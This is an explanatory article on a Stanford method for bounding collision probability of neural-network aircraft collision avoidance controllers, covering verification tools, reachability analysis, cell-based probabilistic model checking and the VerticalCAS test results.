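# Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers: The Work of Sydney Katz and Colleagues

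## Aircraft collision avoidance networks and the limits of earlier proofs

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz, Kyle Julian, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University describe a way to put an upper bound on the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state when its controller, the part that chooses an action from the current state, is a neural network. They submitted it to *Machine Learning* in September 2020, and it appeared online in October 2021 and in print in August 2023. The method combines a program that proves what a network can output over a whole region of inputs with a probabilistic model of how the system moves after each output. They tested it on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close.

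Networks of this kind exist because of a storage problem in aircraft collision avoidance.

### The ACAS X table and its compression

A collision avoidance system is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is called the intruder. The system issues advisories to the pilot, such as "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". The most common measure of its safety is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of less than one collision for every ten NMACs.

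The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules, and as air traffic grew denser it began to alert too often. Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a large table of numbers. For each situation the table holds a score for every available advisory, and ACAS X issues the advisory with the highest score. (Sensors are imprecise, so in practice the system averages the scores over several likely situations, weighted by their probability.)

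The scores come from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. In the version of ACAS X that issues climb and descend advisories, a state has five components: the altitude difference between the aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time $\tau$ until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The reward function gives a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

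A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To find the best one, the designers cut the state space into a finite grid and use dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision. The score of an action is its immediate reward plus the average score of the best action afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The values of $Q$ are the table.

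The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also issues turn advisories, and its horizontal table has seven variables. Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Developers thinned the table by a factor of 180, which still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated that anything under 120 MB would run on existing certified hardware. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores using only 2.4 MB, a reduction by a factor of about 1,000.

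Replacing the table with neural networks seemed to lose little. The first network chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states. It was also 50 times slower than a table lookup, so the authors split the job among 45 small networks. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final set had an NMAC rate of 1.451 in 10,000, effectively the same as the table's 1.472. The networks reversed their advisories slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7% for the table.

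However, regulators accepted the table, not the networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had a technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, since February 2020. On 7 March 2022, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the amendment that allows ACAS X, according to its letter to member states, *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2022). European Union law has allowed ACAS Xa on airliners since 10 March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues treat neural networks as research on compressing the table, and they expect that certifying systems built on machine learning will require new regulatory processes. Storage also remains a problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that the latest variants of one widely known flight management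 computer have 512 MB of memory. They treat the table as the specification, so any state in which a network differs from it counts as an error.

### What a verification tool proves

Ten million simulated encounters test only a finite number of points in the network's continuous input space. The advisory the network selects can change and change back between two tested points.

A neural network verification tool closes that gap for a single decision. The user supplies a box of inputs (say, all altitude differences between 200 and 210 ft and all climb rates between 0 and 5 ft/s) and a statement about the output. The tool either proves that the statement holds at every point in the box or returns a point where it fails. This is feasible because the networks have a simple structure, with each layer computing weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replacing negative results with zero.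 Reluplex, one of the earliest such tools, treats the network as a system of linear equations with these cut-offs added and searches for an input that solves it. ReluVal pushes ranges of values through the layers and splits the box into smaller ones whenever the resulting range is too loose to show whether the statement holds.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared ReluVal and Reluplex with random sampling on a toy problem. They divided the inputs of a small network into 341,523 boxes and listed every action the network could choose in each. Sampling 100 random points per box missed only one of some 344,000 actions. That is a good result for sampling, but a proof cannot miss any. ReluVal found every action in 73 seconds. Reluplex took almost 16 hours and added three spurious actions, which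 actually occurred just outside the edges of their boxes.

A team led by Guy Katz (a different researcher from Sydney Katz) developed Reluplex and used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, for example that the network always alerts when an intruder is directly ahead. These checks are useful, but they concern one decision at one instant. In the slides for her thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Sydney Katz (2023) contrasts the statement that the ownship should descend if the intruder is above and both aircraft are in level flight with the statement that the aircraft should not collide. The second statement concerns the closed loop, meaning the controller and the aircraft taken together over time, where each advisory changes the next state the controller receives.

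A network can satisfy the first kind of statement at every step and still fail the second. Julian and Kochenderfer found such a case when they let the pilot respond up to three seconds late. The ownship is slightly below the intruder, and the network correctly advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs instead and ends up above the intruder. The network then correctly advises a climb, just as the pilot starts the descent. The cycle repeats until the aircraft meet. Checking each advisory separately would not have revealed this problem. A rule against reversing an advisory more than once fixed it.

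One response was to work out, for each advisory, the states in which issuing it still leaves a safe way out, and then to search for cases where the network issues it in any other state. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this with Reluplex in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* and found thousands of unsafe advisories. That number is hard to interpret because the search does not consider whether an aircraft following the network's advice would ever reach those states.

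### Reachability with bounded accelerations

Julian and Kochenderfer's method answers the question of which states can occur. They published it in two versions, the one from March 2019 already mentioned and a fuller one in December, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Since parts of ACAS X were not public, they built open-source imitations: VerticalCAS, which issues climb and descend advisories, and HorizontalCAS, which issues turns. (The networks in the 2021 paper descend from VerticalCAS.)

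The analysis divides the state space into box-shaped cells and treats each cell as a single unit. For each cell, a verification tool lists every advisory the network could issue anywhere inside it. For each advisory, the analysis uses the equations of motion and an assumed range of accelerations to compute the region the aircraft could occupy one second later. Every cell that this region touches counts as reachable. The analysis repeats this step from all the reachable cells, second by second, until an NMAC cell becomes reachable or the reachable set stops changing.

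The analysis always rounds toward danger. If a cell's list holds two advisories, the analysis allows both at every point in the cell, and if the next region overlaps even a corner of a cell, the analysis counts the entire cell as reachable. So if the analysis finds no reachable NMAC cell, the real network cannot cause an NMAC as long as the aircraft keep to the assumed accelerations. Finding a reachable NMAC cell does not prove that the network can cause an NMAC, because the cell may be reachable only as a result of the rounding.

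For VerticalCAS, the December version used 653,600 cells and 52.5 million ReluVal queries, which took about five and a half hours of processor time. It assumed that the intruder flew level. In the strictest setting, a pilot with an ordinary climb or descend advisory accelerated in the correct direction at exactly 12.2 ft/s² (just over a third of gravity), and a pilot with no alert could accelerate up or down at no more than 3 ft/s². Under these assumptions, no NMAC was reachable. The aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation, and they stayed apart at all later times.

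Loosening every acceleration limit by 2 ft/s² reduced the guaranteed separation to 215 ft. With 4 ft/s² of slack it fell to 113 ft, and with 5 ft/s² to 101 ft, one foot outside the NMAC limit. With 6 ft/s² it fell to 12 ft, and the proof no longer held.

The safety proof for HorizontalCAS was more fragile. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, and it proved a separation of 1,046 ft when both aircraft kept exactly to their assumed turn rates. Allowing slight deviations from those rates made an NMAC reachable. For the proof to tolerate turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second, the authors had to retrain the networks to alert more readily and make the intruder slower than the ownship, at 185 ft/s against 200. The proof failed at equal speeds because an intruder as capable as the ownship can in principle chase it down.

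### From yes or no to a probability

These failures are weak evidence of how dangerous the networks are. Julian and Kochenderfer write that reachability analysis determines whether an NMAC is possible "with any probability, no matter how small". Suppose a pilot has a one-in-five chance each second of accelerating the wrong way, independently of earlier seconds. A path to collision that needs ten such seconds in a row has a probability of about one in ten million. The analysis would return "unsafe" for a network with such a path, just as it would for one that steers the aircraft into the intruder every time.

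The toy problem in the March paper shows how wide the gap can be. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top, while a disturbance interferes with its engine. Reachability analysis guaranteed that the car would reach the top for disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's force. In simulations where the disturbance always pushed against the car, it reached the top with disturbances of up to half the engine's force. When the disturbance was random, its size made no difference to the longest time the car took.

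Keeping a "safe" verdict requires assuming gentler flying than the system was designed for. In the MDP that produced the VerticalCAS table, a pilot with no alert may accelerate by up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, and the intruder may accelerate too. Even the loosest setting that passed the December analysis allowed that pilot only 8 ft/s² and kept the intruder level. When such a proof succeeds, it is stronger than a probabilistic guarantee, because it holds for every combination of accelerations within the limits and needs no probabilities. But Katz and colleagues object in the 2021 paper that its assumptions are strong, and that once they are relaxed, some unlikely combination of accelerations will probably make the proof fail.

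Their alternative is to compute how likely an NMAC is. Probabilistic model checking is the established technique for this: it computes the probability that a probabilistic model satisfies a stated property, here "the aircraft eventually reach an NMAC". Call the set of unsafe states $B$, and let $P(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching $B$ from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. For a state in $B$, $P(s) = 1$. For any other state,

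$$P(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, P(s')$$

The risk in a state is the average of the risks in the states that may follow it, weighted by how likely each state is.

Take an encounter with two states, "far" and "near", which can end in an NMAC (risk 1) or with the aircraft safely past each other (risk 0). Under some fixed policy, the aircraft in the far state pass safely with probability 0.9 and move to the near state with probability 0.1. From the near state they reach an NMAC with probability 0.2, return to the far state with probability 0.5 and pass safely with probability 0.3. The recursion gives two equations:

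$$P(\text{far}) = 0.1\,P(\text{near}), \qquad P(\text{near}) = 0.2 + 0.5\,P(\text{far})$$

A computer solves them by starting both probabilities at zero and applying the equations repeatedly. The first pass gives 0.2 for near and then 0.02 for far, the second gives 0.21 and 0.021, and the values settle at about 0.2105 and 0.02105. An encounter that starts far apart therefore ends in an NMAC about 2% of the time. If the 0.2 were lowered to one in a billion, with the difference added to the probability of passing safely, the risk from the far state would drop to about one in ten billion, but reachability analysis would still return "unsafe".

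The recursion has the same form as the equation used to compute the ACAS X table, with a reward of one in unsafe states and zero elsewhere, so the same kind of dynamic programming solves it. But the recursion covers a finite list of states with one action for each, while a neural network accepts any altitude and climb rate within a continuous range.

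## How the method works: an agent on a slippery floor

Katz and colleagues get around this by applying the recursion to cells instead of single states. There are finitely many cells, but each contains many states, which may differ in the action the network takes and in where that action leads. The method assumes the worst case for both.

The authors explain it with a small example. An agent moves on a square floor, 20 units on each side, with a pit in the middle and a goal in the upper right corner. A neural network reads the agent's position and chooses up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so the agent moves one unit in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and one unit in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. The aim is to bound the probability of falling into the pit from each starting point. (This only makes sense if the agent stops at the goal. On a bounded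 floor, an agent that kept slipping forever would fall in sooner or later.)

### A list of actions for each cell

Step one works as in Julian and Kochenderfer's reachability analysis. For each cell $c$, a verification tool finds the set $\mathcal{A}_c$ of actions that the network could choose somewhere in the cell, and the analysis treats all of them as possible at every point in $c$. In the bottom left cell, for example, the network chooses right at some points and up at others, so $\mathcal{A}_c$ contains both.

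The result is an overapproximated policy, $\tilde\pi$. The network's own policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state, while $\tilde\pi$ assigns a set of actions to each cell. For any point in the cell, this set includes the action the network takes there, but it can also include actions the network doesn't take there, such as going up from a point where it goes right. Any action the tool cannot rule out also stays in the set, which makes the estimate more cautious but not wrong.

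### The worst action and the worst landing cell

Step two computes a number $\tilde P(c)$ for each cell, which is meant to be at least as high as the true risk anywhere in it. Cells that overlap the pit, even partly, get the value 1. For all others,

$$\tilde P(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c,a)\, \tilde P(c')$$

This is the earlier recursion with cells in place of states, and with a maximum that picks the most dangerous action in the set.

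The transition probabilities need more care, because an action does not take all points of a cell to the same place. The authors assume that every action has a finite number of outcomes, where outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$. On the slippery floor there are four, one for each direction. If the whole cell shifts one unit up, it will usually overlap several other cells. Let $\mathcal{C}'_i$ be the set of cells that the shifted region overlaps under outcome $i$. The method assigns all of $p_i$ to the most dangerous of them, the one with the highest $\tilde P$. Call that cell $w_i$. The probability of moving from $c$ to $c'$ is then the total probability of the outcomes whose worst cell is $c'$:

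$$T(c' \mid c,a) = \sum_{i \,:\, w_i = c'} p_i$$

Putting the two equations together gives a shorter form:

$$\tilde P(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_i} \tilde P(c')$$

The paper illustrates this with the action "up" in a cell above and to the right of the pit. The highest values among the cells that the four shifted regions overlap are 0.0, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.02. Katz and colleagues do not say which value belongs to which direction, but the order up, down, left, right fits the position of the pit. With that order, the update is

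$$0.7 \times 0.0 + 0.1 \times 0.13 + 0.1 \times 0.13 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.028$$

As an invented variation that keeps the paper's four values, suppose the tool had found a second possible action in this cell, "left". The 0.7 then applies to the move left, and the sum becomes $0.7 \times 0.13 + 0.1 \times (0.0 + 0.13 + 0.02) = 0.106$. The cell gets the higher of the two actions' sums, 0.106, even if the network goes left in only a tiny part of the cell.

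### When the result is an upper bound

The true risk $P(s)$ is at most $\tilde P(c)$ for every state $s$ in $c$. The proof is by induction on the sweeps of the two recursions, which both start with 1 for the pit and 0 everywhere else. The bound holds at the start because every cell that touches the pit has the value 1. Suppose it holds after some number of sweeps. For any point $s$ in $c$, the action the network chooses is in $\mathcal{A}_c$, because the tool does not miss any action the network can choose in $c$. Under each outcome, the agent lands in one of the cells in $\mathcal{C}'_i$, and the analysis uses a value at least as high as that cell's. The weighted sum is therefore at least as high as the true one, and taking the maximum over actions can only raise it. So the bound also holds after the next sweep, and in the limit.

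A computer stops before the limit, though. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) explain in *Sound Value Iteration* that the $k$-th sweep, starting from zero, gives the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps. These values approach the final one from below. After $k$ sweeps, the argument above therefore bounds only the probability of falling in within $k$ steps.

Programs commonly stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold, but the remaining error can be much larger than that threshold. Quatmann and Katoen built an MDP with a true probability of 0.75. Two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, returned 0.7248 with the threshold set to one in a million. Hartmanns and Kaminski write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the remaining error.

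If updating every cell once more raises no value, the values are upper bounds, which closes the gap. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proves this for every finite MDP. The result also holds for the cells, because choosing the worst landing cell amounts to giving an opponent extra actions. The proof works because raising the values that go into an update never lowers the values that come out. Sweeps that start from zero therefore never exceed sweeps that start from the values being tested, and those sweeps never rise above their starting values.

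Values from a run that started at zero will usually fail this check because they are still rising. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore raise them slightly and test the raised values. In their example, the true probability is 0.5. A first guess of 0.47 rose to 0.476 after an update, so it failed. A later guess of 0.524 fell to 0.519, which confirmed 0.524 as an upper bound.

Another option, interval iteration, runs a second series of sweeps downwards from one and stops when the two series are close together. It needs some preparation because the equations can have several solutions. If the agent stops at the goal, for example, the equation for a goal cell only sets its value equal to itself, so any value satisfies it. The sweeps from zero leave the correct value of 0 there, but the sweeps from one leave 1 unless someone fixes the goal at 0 beforehand. Interval iteration can also be slow. On Quatmann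 and Katoen's example, it took roughly 300,000 iterations to give the right answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic usually break the condition that no value rises. Rounding every result upwards when iterating from above helps, and they do the final check with exact fractions.

Katz and colleagues' published algorithm starts at zero and repeats "until convergence", without a check of this kind. The agent on the slippery floor can wander for any number of steps, so strictly speaking the values are not proven upper bounds when the algorithm stops. The shortfall is probably tiny compared with the safety margin built into the estimate. The problem mostly goes away in the aircraft model, because the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation starts at 40 seconds or less and falls by one second per step. The values therefore settle exactly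 after 40 sweeps, as long as no cell spans several of these times.

### Where the excess caution comes from

The authors distinguish two kinds of error. Policy overapproximation error arises in cells with several possible actions, because the analysis uses the most dangerous action at every point in the cell. Worst-case transition error arises even in cells with only one possible action, because the analysis uses the most dangerous cell each outcome could land in.

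The paper's example cell illustrates the size of the transition error. The lowest values that its shifted regions overlap are 0.0, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.0. Using these instead of the highest values would give 0.015 rather than 0.028. The true value for any one point may lie between the two, because the worst landing cell for one outcome may be reachable only from the left edge of the example cell, and the worst for another only from the right edge.

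Over many steps, such errors can make the bound useless. Take an invented example, a long corridor with a pit in its first 1.5 units. The network always goes right, away from the pit. The agent moves one unit right with probability 0.7, slips one unit left with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. An agent that starts between 3 and 4.5 units along the corridor falls in with a probability of at most 1/49, or about 2%. (The chance of ever ending up one unit further left is 1/7, and it has to happen at least twice.)

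If the corridor is divided into cells 1.5 units long, a step to the right from the cell between 3 and 4.5 leads to the region between 4 and 5.5, which still overlaps the original cell. That cell is closer to the pit than the next one, so the analysis puts the agent back in it. The agent therefore never moves away from the pit in the analysis, while each slip takes it one cell closer, so the computed probability of falling in is 1. With cells half as long, the bound for the same stretch of corridor drops to about 7%.

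Using small cells everywhere would fix this but would require far too many of them, so the method uses small cells only where they make a difference.

### Adaptive verification

An algorithm called adaptive verification chooses the cells before the solving starts, to reduce the policy overapproximation error. It begins with a single cell that covers the whole floor, and the verification tool lists the possible actions in that cell. If more than one action is possible and the cell is above a minimum size set by the user, the algorithm splits the cell and examines each piece in turn. It finishes when every cell either has one possible action or has reached the minimum size. This produces large cells where the network always does the same thing and strips of small cells along the boundaries where its choice changes.

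Calls to the verification tool are expensive, so it matters how the algorithm splits. The authors tested two rules:

- "All split" halves the cell along every dimension. On the floor, this turns one cell into four.
- "Informed split" first runs the network at the corners of the cell, which is cheap. If two corners give different actions, the cell must contain at least two, and the algorithm can split it without calling the tool.

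The algorithm also uses the corners to decide which way to split a cell. Suppose the network chooses "up" at both left corners and "right" at both right corners. The action changes from left to right but not from bottom to top, so the algorithm splits the cell into a left and a right half. If the network chooses the same action at every corner, the algorithm still has to call the tool, because the network may choose a different action somewhere inside the cell. After a split, the tool only needs to test the actions that were possible in the larger cell.

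On the slippery floor both rules concentrate small cells along the boundaries, and informed split produces fewer cells overall.

### Splitting during solving

Adaptive verification does not account for risk when it splits cells. It makes fine cuts along a boundary between two actions even in a far corner where both are equally safe, and it can leave one big cell next to the pit if the network chooses the same action throughout. The algorithm that solves for the probabilities therefore splits more cells as it runs, using its current estimates to find the cells that matter for risk.

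In each sweep it first computes, for every cell and each of its possible actions, how much the landing cells differ:

$$\text{transitionRange} = \max_i \left[ \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_i} \tilde P(c') - \min_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_i} \tilde P(c') \right]$$

For the paper's example cell, the highest and lowest values differ by 0, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.02 under the four outcomes, so the transition range is the largest of these, 0.10.

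If the largest range exceeds a threshold and the cell is above the minimum size, the algorithm splits it. The pieces have smaller landing regions, which tend to overlap fewer cells. If the range is below the threshold, the algorithm goes ahead with the update and computes a value $\tilde P(c,a)$ for each possible action. (The printed pseudocode takes a maximum over the current cell's actions where it should use those of the landing cell, which looks like a misprint.) It then compares the actions:

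$$\text{actionRange} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \tilde P(c,a) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \tilde P(c,a)$$

With the invented second action from before, the action range is $0.106 - 0.028 = 0.078$. If this exceeds the action threshold, the algorithm splits the cell and runs the verification tool again on the pieces. Some of the pieces may have only one possible action. If the actions are about equally risky, the range is small and the cell can stay as it is.

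It helps that the algorithm splits cells during the solving rather than afterwards. In the corridor with long cells, every value ends up at 1, so a transition range computed at the end would be zero everywhere and the algorithm would not split anything. In the first sweep, however, the pit has the value 1 and all other cells have 0, so the cell next to the pit has a transition range of 1 and the algorithm splits it immediately.

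The bound is valid for any set of cells, so badly chosen thresholds can only make it less accurate or slower to compute. The thresholds also limit how far off the bound can be, because each step adds at most the sum of the transition and action thresholds to the error. With both at 0.005, the bound on the probability of falling in within 20 steps is at most 0.2 too high. This assumes that the cells line up with the edge of the pit and that no cell has reached the minimum size with its ranges still above the thresholds.

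On the slippery floor, adaptive verification and splitting during solving together gave estimates similar to those from small cells everywhere, with far fewer cells.

### Limits on scale

In the worst case, the algorithms split every cell down to the minimum size. If that size allows 100 divisions per input, a network with two inputs needs 10,000 cells, one with four needs 100 million, and one with ten needs $10^{20}$. The worst-case number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, both for adaptive verification and for splitting during solving. Katz and colleagues expect the algorithms to do much better in practice, because controllers tend to choose the same action over large regions and only part of the state space is dangerous.

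Informed split also scales poorly, because the number of corners doubles with each added input, from 4 for two inputs to 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. For networks with many inputs, the paper suggests deciding where to cut with gradients instead, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input.

The method also depends on what verification tools can handle. Larger cells mean fewer queries, but each query tends to be harder. In 2021, Katz and colleagues wrote that the tools worked best on small networks with simple architectures. The tools are now tested on much larger ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists benchmarks ranging from the ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

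This gives Katz and colleagues only limited help, because they need an answer for every part of the input space, while a typical competition problem for an image classifier concerns small changes to a single picture. They also need the answers quickly. The competition allowed an average of almost two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS involved tens of millions of queries and took less than half a millisecond for each.

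Katz and colleagues say that the method will not scale to controllers with high-dimensional inputs such as images. In her thesis defence, Katz gave the example of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from an image of 128 pixels. A cell in that input space has $2^{128}$ corners, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. She also pointed out that it is clear which altitudes and climb rates are plausible but not which images are, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Most combinations of pixel values look nothing like what a camera on a runway would record.

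## The aircraft test: model, results and cost

The collision avoidance networks suit the method much better than a network that reads camera images does. Each has only four inputs, all physical quantities with known ranges. This allowed Katz and colleagues to look for a bound that holds for every starting state.

### VerticalCAS and its motion model

The networks come from VerticalCAS, the open-source imitation of ACAS X. The code, *VerticalCAS* (2018) from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), computes a score table and then trains networks to reproduce it. A state has the same five variables as in ACAS X. The intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $h$, ranges from -8,000 to 8,000 ft. The vertical rates of the ownship, $\dot h_0$, and the intruder, $\dot h_1$, range from -100 to 100 ft/s. The countdown $\tau$ starts at 40 seconds or less, and the fifth variable is the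 previous advisory.

There are nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no alert. The others are "do not climb", "do not descend", climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and strengthened climbs and descents at 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min.

Julian and Kochenderfer's original table covers 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 GB. Each previous advisory has its own network, which takes the other four variables as inputs. The networks have five hidden layers of 25 units and output nine scores, one per advisory. The networks in the 2019 reachability proof had the same structure but no input for the intruder's vertical rate. Those nine networks took up 103 KB and matched the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. The fourth input adds only 25 weights to each network, so the nine networks in the 2021 test take up about 104 KB.

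The motion model works in steps of one second. In each step, both aircraft accelerate at a constant rate, and the relative altitude changes as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + \dot h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_1 - \dot h_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_0$$

Each vertical rate then changes by that aircraft's acceleration, and $\tau$ falls by one. The intruder's acceleration is $-g/8$, 0 or $g/8$ with equal probability, where $g/8$ is about 4 ft/s².

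The ownship responds to each advisory one step late. After "clear of conflict", it keeps its vertical rate with probability 0.34 and accelerates up or down at $g/3$ (10.7 ft/s²) with probability 0.33 each. After an ordinary descend advisory, it accelerates down at $g/3$ with probability 0.5, down at $g/2$ with probability 0.3, and up (the wrong way) at $g/3$ with probability 0.2. Climb advisories use the same values with the directions reversed, and strengthened advisories replace the most likely acceleration with $g/2.5$. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so each step has nine possible outcomes.

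An NMAC in this model is any state with $\tau = 0$ and less than 100 ft of vertical separation.

### The simplified test

The authors first fixed the intruder's vertical rate at -90 ft/s, a descent of 5,400 ft/min, to make the results easier to compute and plot. They chose a steep descent because most of the excess caution in their early experiments occurred at high vertical rates.

The first step is to list the possible advisories in each cell. With every cell at the minimum size, this took 235.5 seconds on a desktop processor. Adaptive verification took 21.9 seconds with the all split rule and 5.5 seconds with informed split. When the intruder's rate could vary, all split took 2,500 seconds and informed split took 656. Uniform cells would have taken an estimated 16,000 seconds.

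Katz and colleagues then solved for the probabilities on five processor cores, varying the amount of splitting during solving. The bound in the last column is the highest value of any cell with 40 seconds left.

| Splitting during solving | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Transition threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Transition threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
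| Transition threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Transition and action thresholds 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

All five rows use the same networks and motion model, so the bound falls from 1.0 to 0.0268 entirely because it becomes less conservative. Adaptive verification alone gives a useless bound because, as in the corridor example, cells can be too large even where the network always chooses the same action.

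Most of the new, smaller cells lie in a narrow band where the intruder is most dangerous. For an intruder descending at 90 ft/s toward a level ownship, this band includes the points 900 ft above with 10 seconds left and 3,600 ft above with 40 seconds left. The algorithm leaves most other cells unchanged, so even the finest partition in the table has about 5% of the 236 million cells that uniform splitting would need.

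In this test, the action threshold quadrupled the solving time but lowered the bound by only 12%. Katz and colleagues suggest that adaptive verification had already dealt with most of the policy error.

### The full test

With the intruder's vertical rate free to vary, the analysis took about ten days on nine cores (roughly 2,160 core-hours). The initial verification took only about 11 minutes, so nearly all of the time went to solving for the probabilities and splitting cells along the way. To keep the computation manageable, Katz and colleagues gradually raised the action threshold as it ran. They expect more computing power to tighten the bound.

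The highest bound for any state with 40 seconds left was 0.0605, in a cell where both aircraft are descending steeply. The ownship descends at 99 to 100 ft/s, which is the limit of the modelled range and more than twice the strongest rate the system advises. The intruder is about 660 ft below and descends at about 78 ft/s. If neither changed its rate, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds and be about 215 ft below it when they lost horizontal separation.

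Less extreme starting conditions had lower bounds. The bound was 0.0473 with both aircraft in level flight and no previous alert, 0.0462 with the ownship climbing at 60 ft/s towards or away from a level intruder, and 0.0437 with both climbing at that rate.

Katz and colleagues compared these results with two estimates. The first came from ordinary probabilistic model checking of the lookup table under the same motion model, and it can be too low because they interpolated between the table's grid points. The second came from simulating the networks in 1,000 encounters from each of various starting states. If the true probability is 0.04, an estimate from 1,000 runs is typically off by about 0.006. Only the bound for the networks is a guarantee, and it holds only for aircraft that move as the model assumes.

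All three methods found the danger in the same regions. In level flight, the bound was at or above both estimates at every value of $\tau$. The paper calls the bound tight, but it plots the three curves on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives no numbers for the two estimates at 40 seconds. A risk of 0.01 and a bound of 0.047 would look almost the same at that scale, so it is unclear how much of the 0.0473 is real risk under the model and how much is overestimate.

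The method also helped with debugging. Early in the project, it exposed a bounds error in how the network policy was generated, which the authors think they could easily have missed otherwise.

### What 0.0605 means

Under the motion model, the probability of an NMAC is at most 6.05%, whatever the starting altitudes and vertical rates are with 40 seconds left.

The bound is not a collision rate in service, because most flights never enter an encounter like this and most NMACs do not end in a collision. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues put the actual rate for jet transport aircraft at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Turning the bound into a rate would require knowing how often each starting state occurs.

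Developers of collision avoidance systems get this information from encounter models, which they fit to radar recordings of real traffic. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, tested an early relative of ACAS X on half a million encounters from such a model. The probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 100,000. That average includes many encounters that would have ended safely without any alert, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.0605.

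The bound also applies only to encounters that start with 40 seconds left. If an intruder turns into the ownship's path with 15 seconds left, the bound for 15 seconds applies instead, and it can be much higher.

A more telling comparison is with a system that never alerts. The authors do not report one, but their motion model allows a rough calculation. Suppose both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude. Without alerts, the ownship's random accelerations have a standard deviation of 8.7 ft/s² and the intruder's 3.3 ft/s², which combine to 9.3 ft/s². An acceleration $a$ in a step that begins with $k$ seconds left shifts the final altitude difference by $(k - \tfrac{1}{2})\,a$. The standard deviation of the final difference is therefore

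$$9.3 \times \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{40} \left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2} \approx 1{,}360 \text{ ft}$$

An NMAC requires the difference to end up in a window 200 ft wide around zero. If the final difference is roughly normally distributed, the probability of this is

$$\frac{200}{1{,}360\,\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.059$$

So a system that never alerted would have a risk of about 6% from this start, and the networks have a proven bound of 4.7%. The proof alone establishes a reduction of only about a fifth. For the worst case over all starting states, 6.05%, it establishes no clear improvement over never alerting. In the simplified test, the same calculation gives a risk of 6.3% without alerts, and the bound is 2.68%, a proven reduction of more than half.

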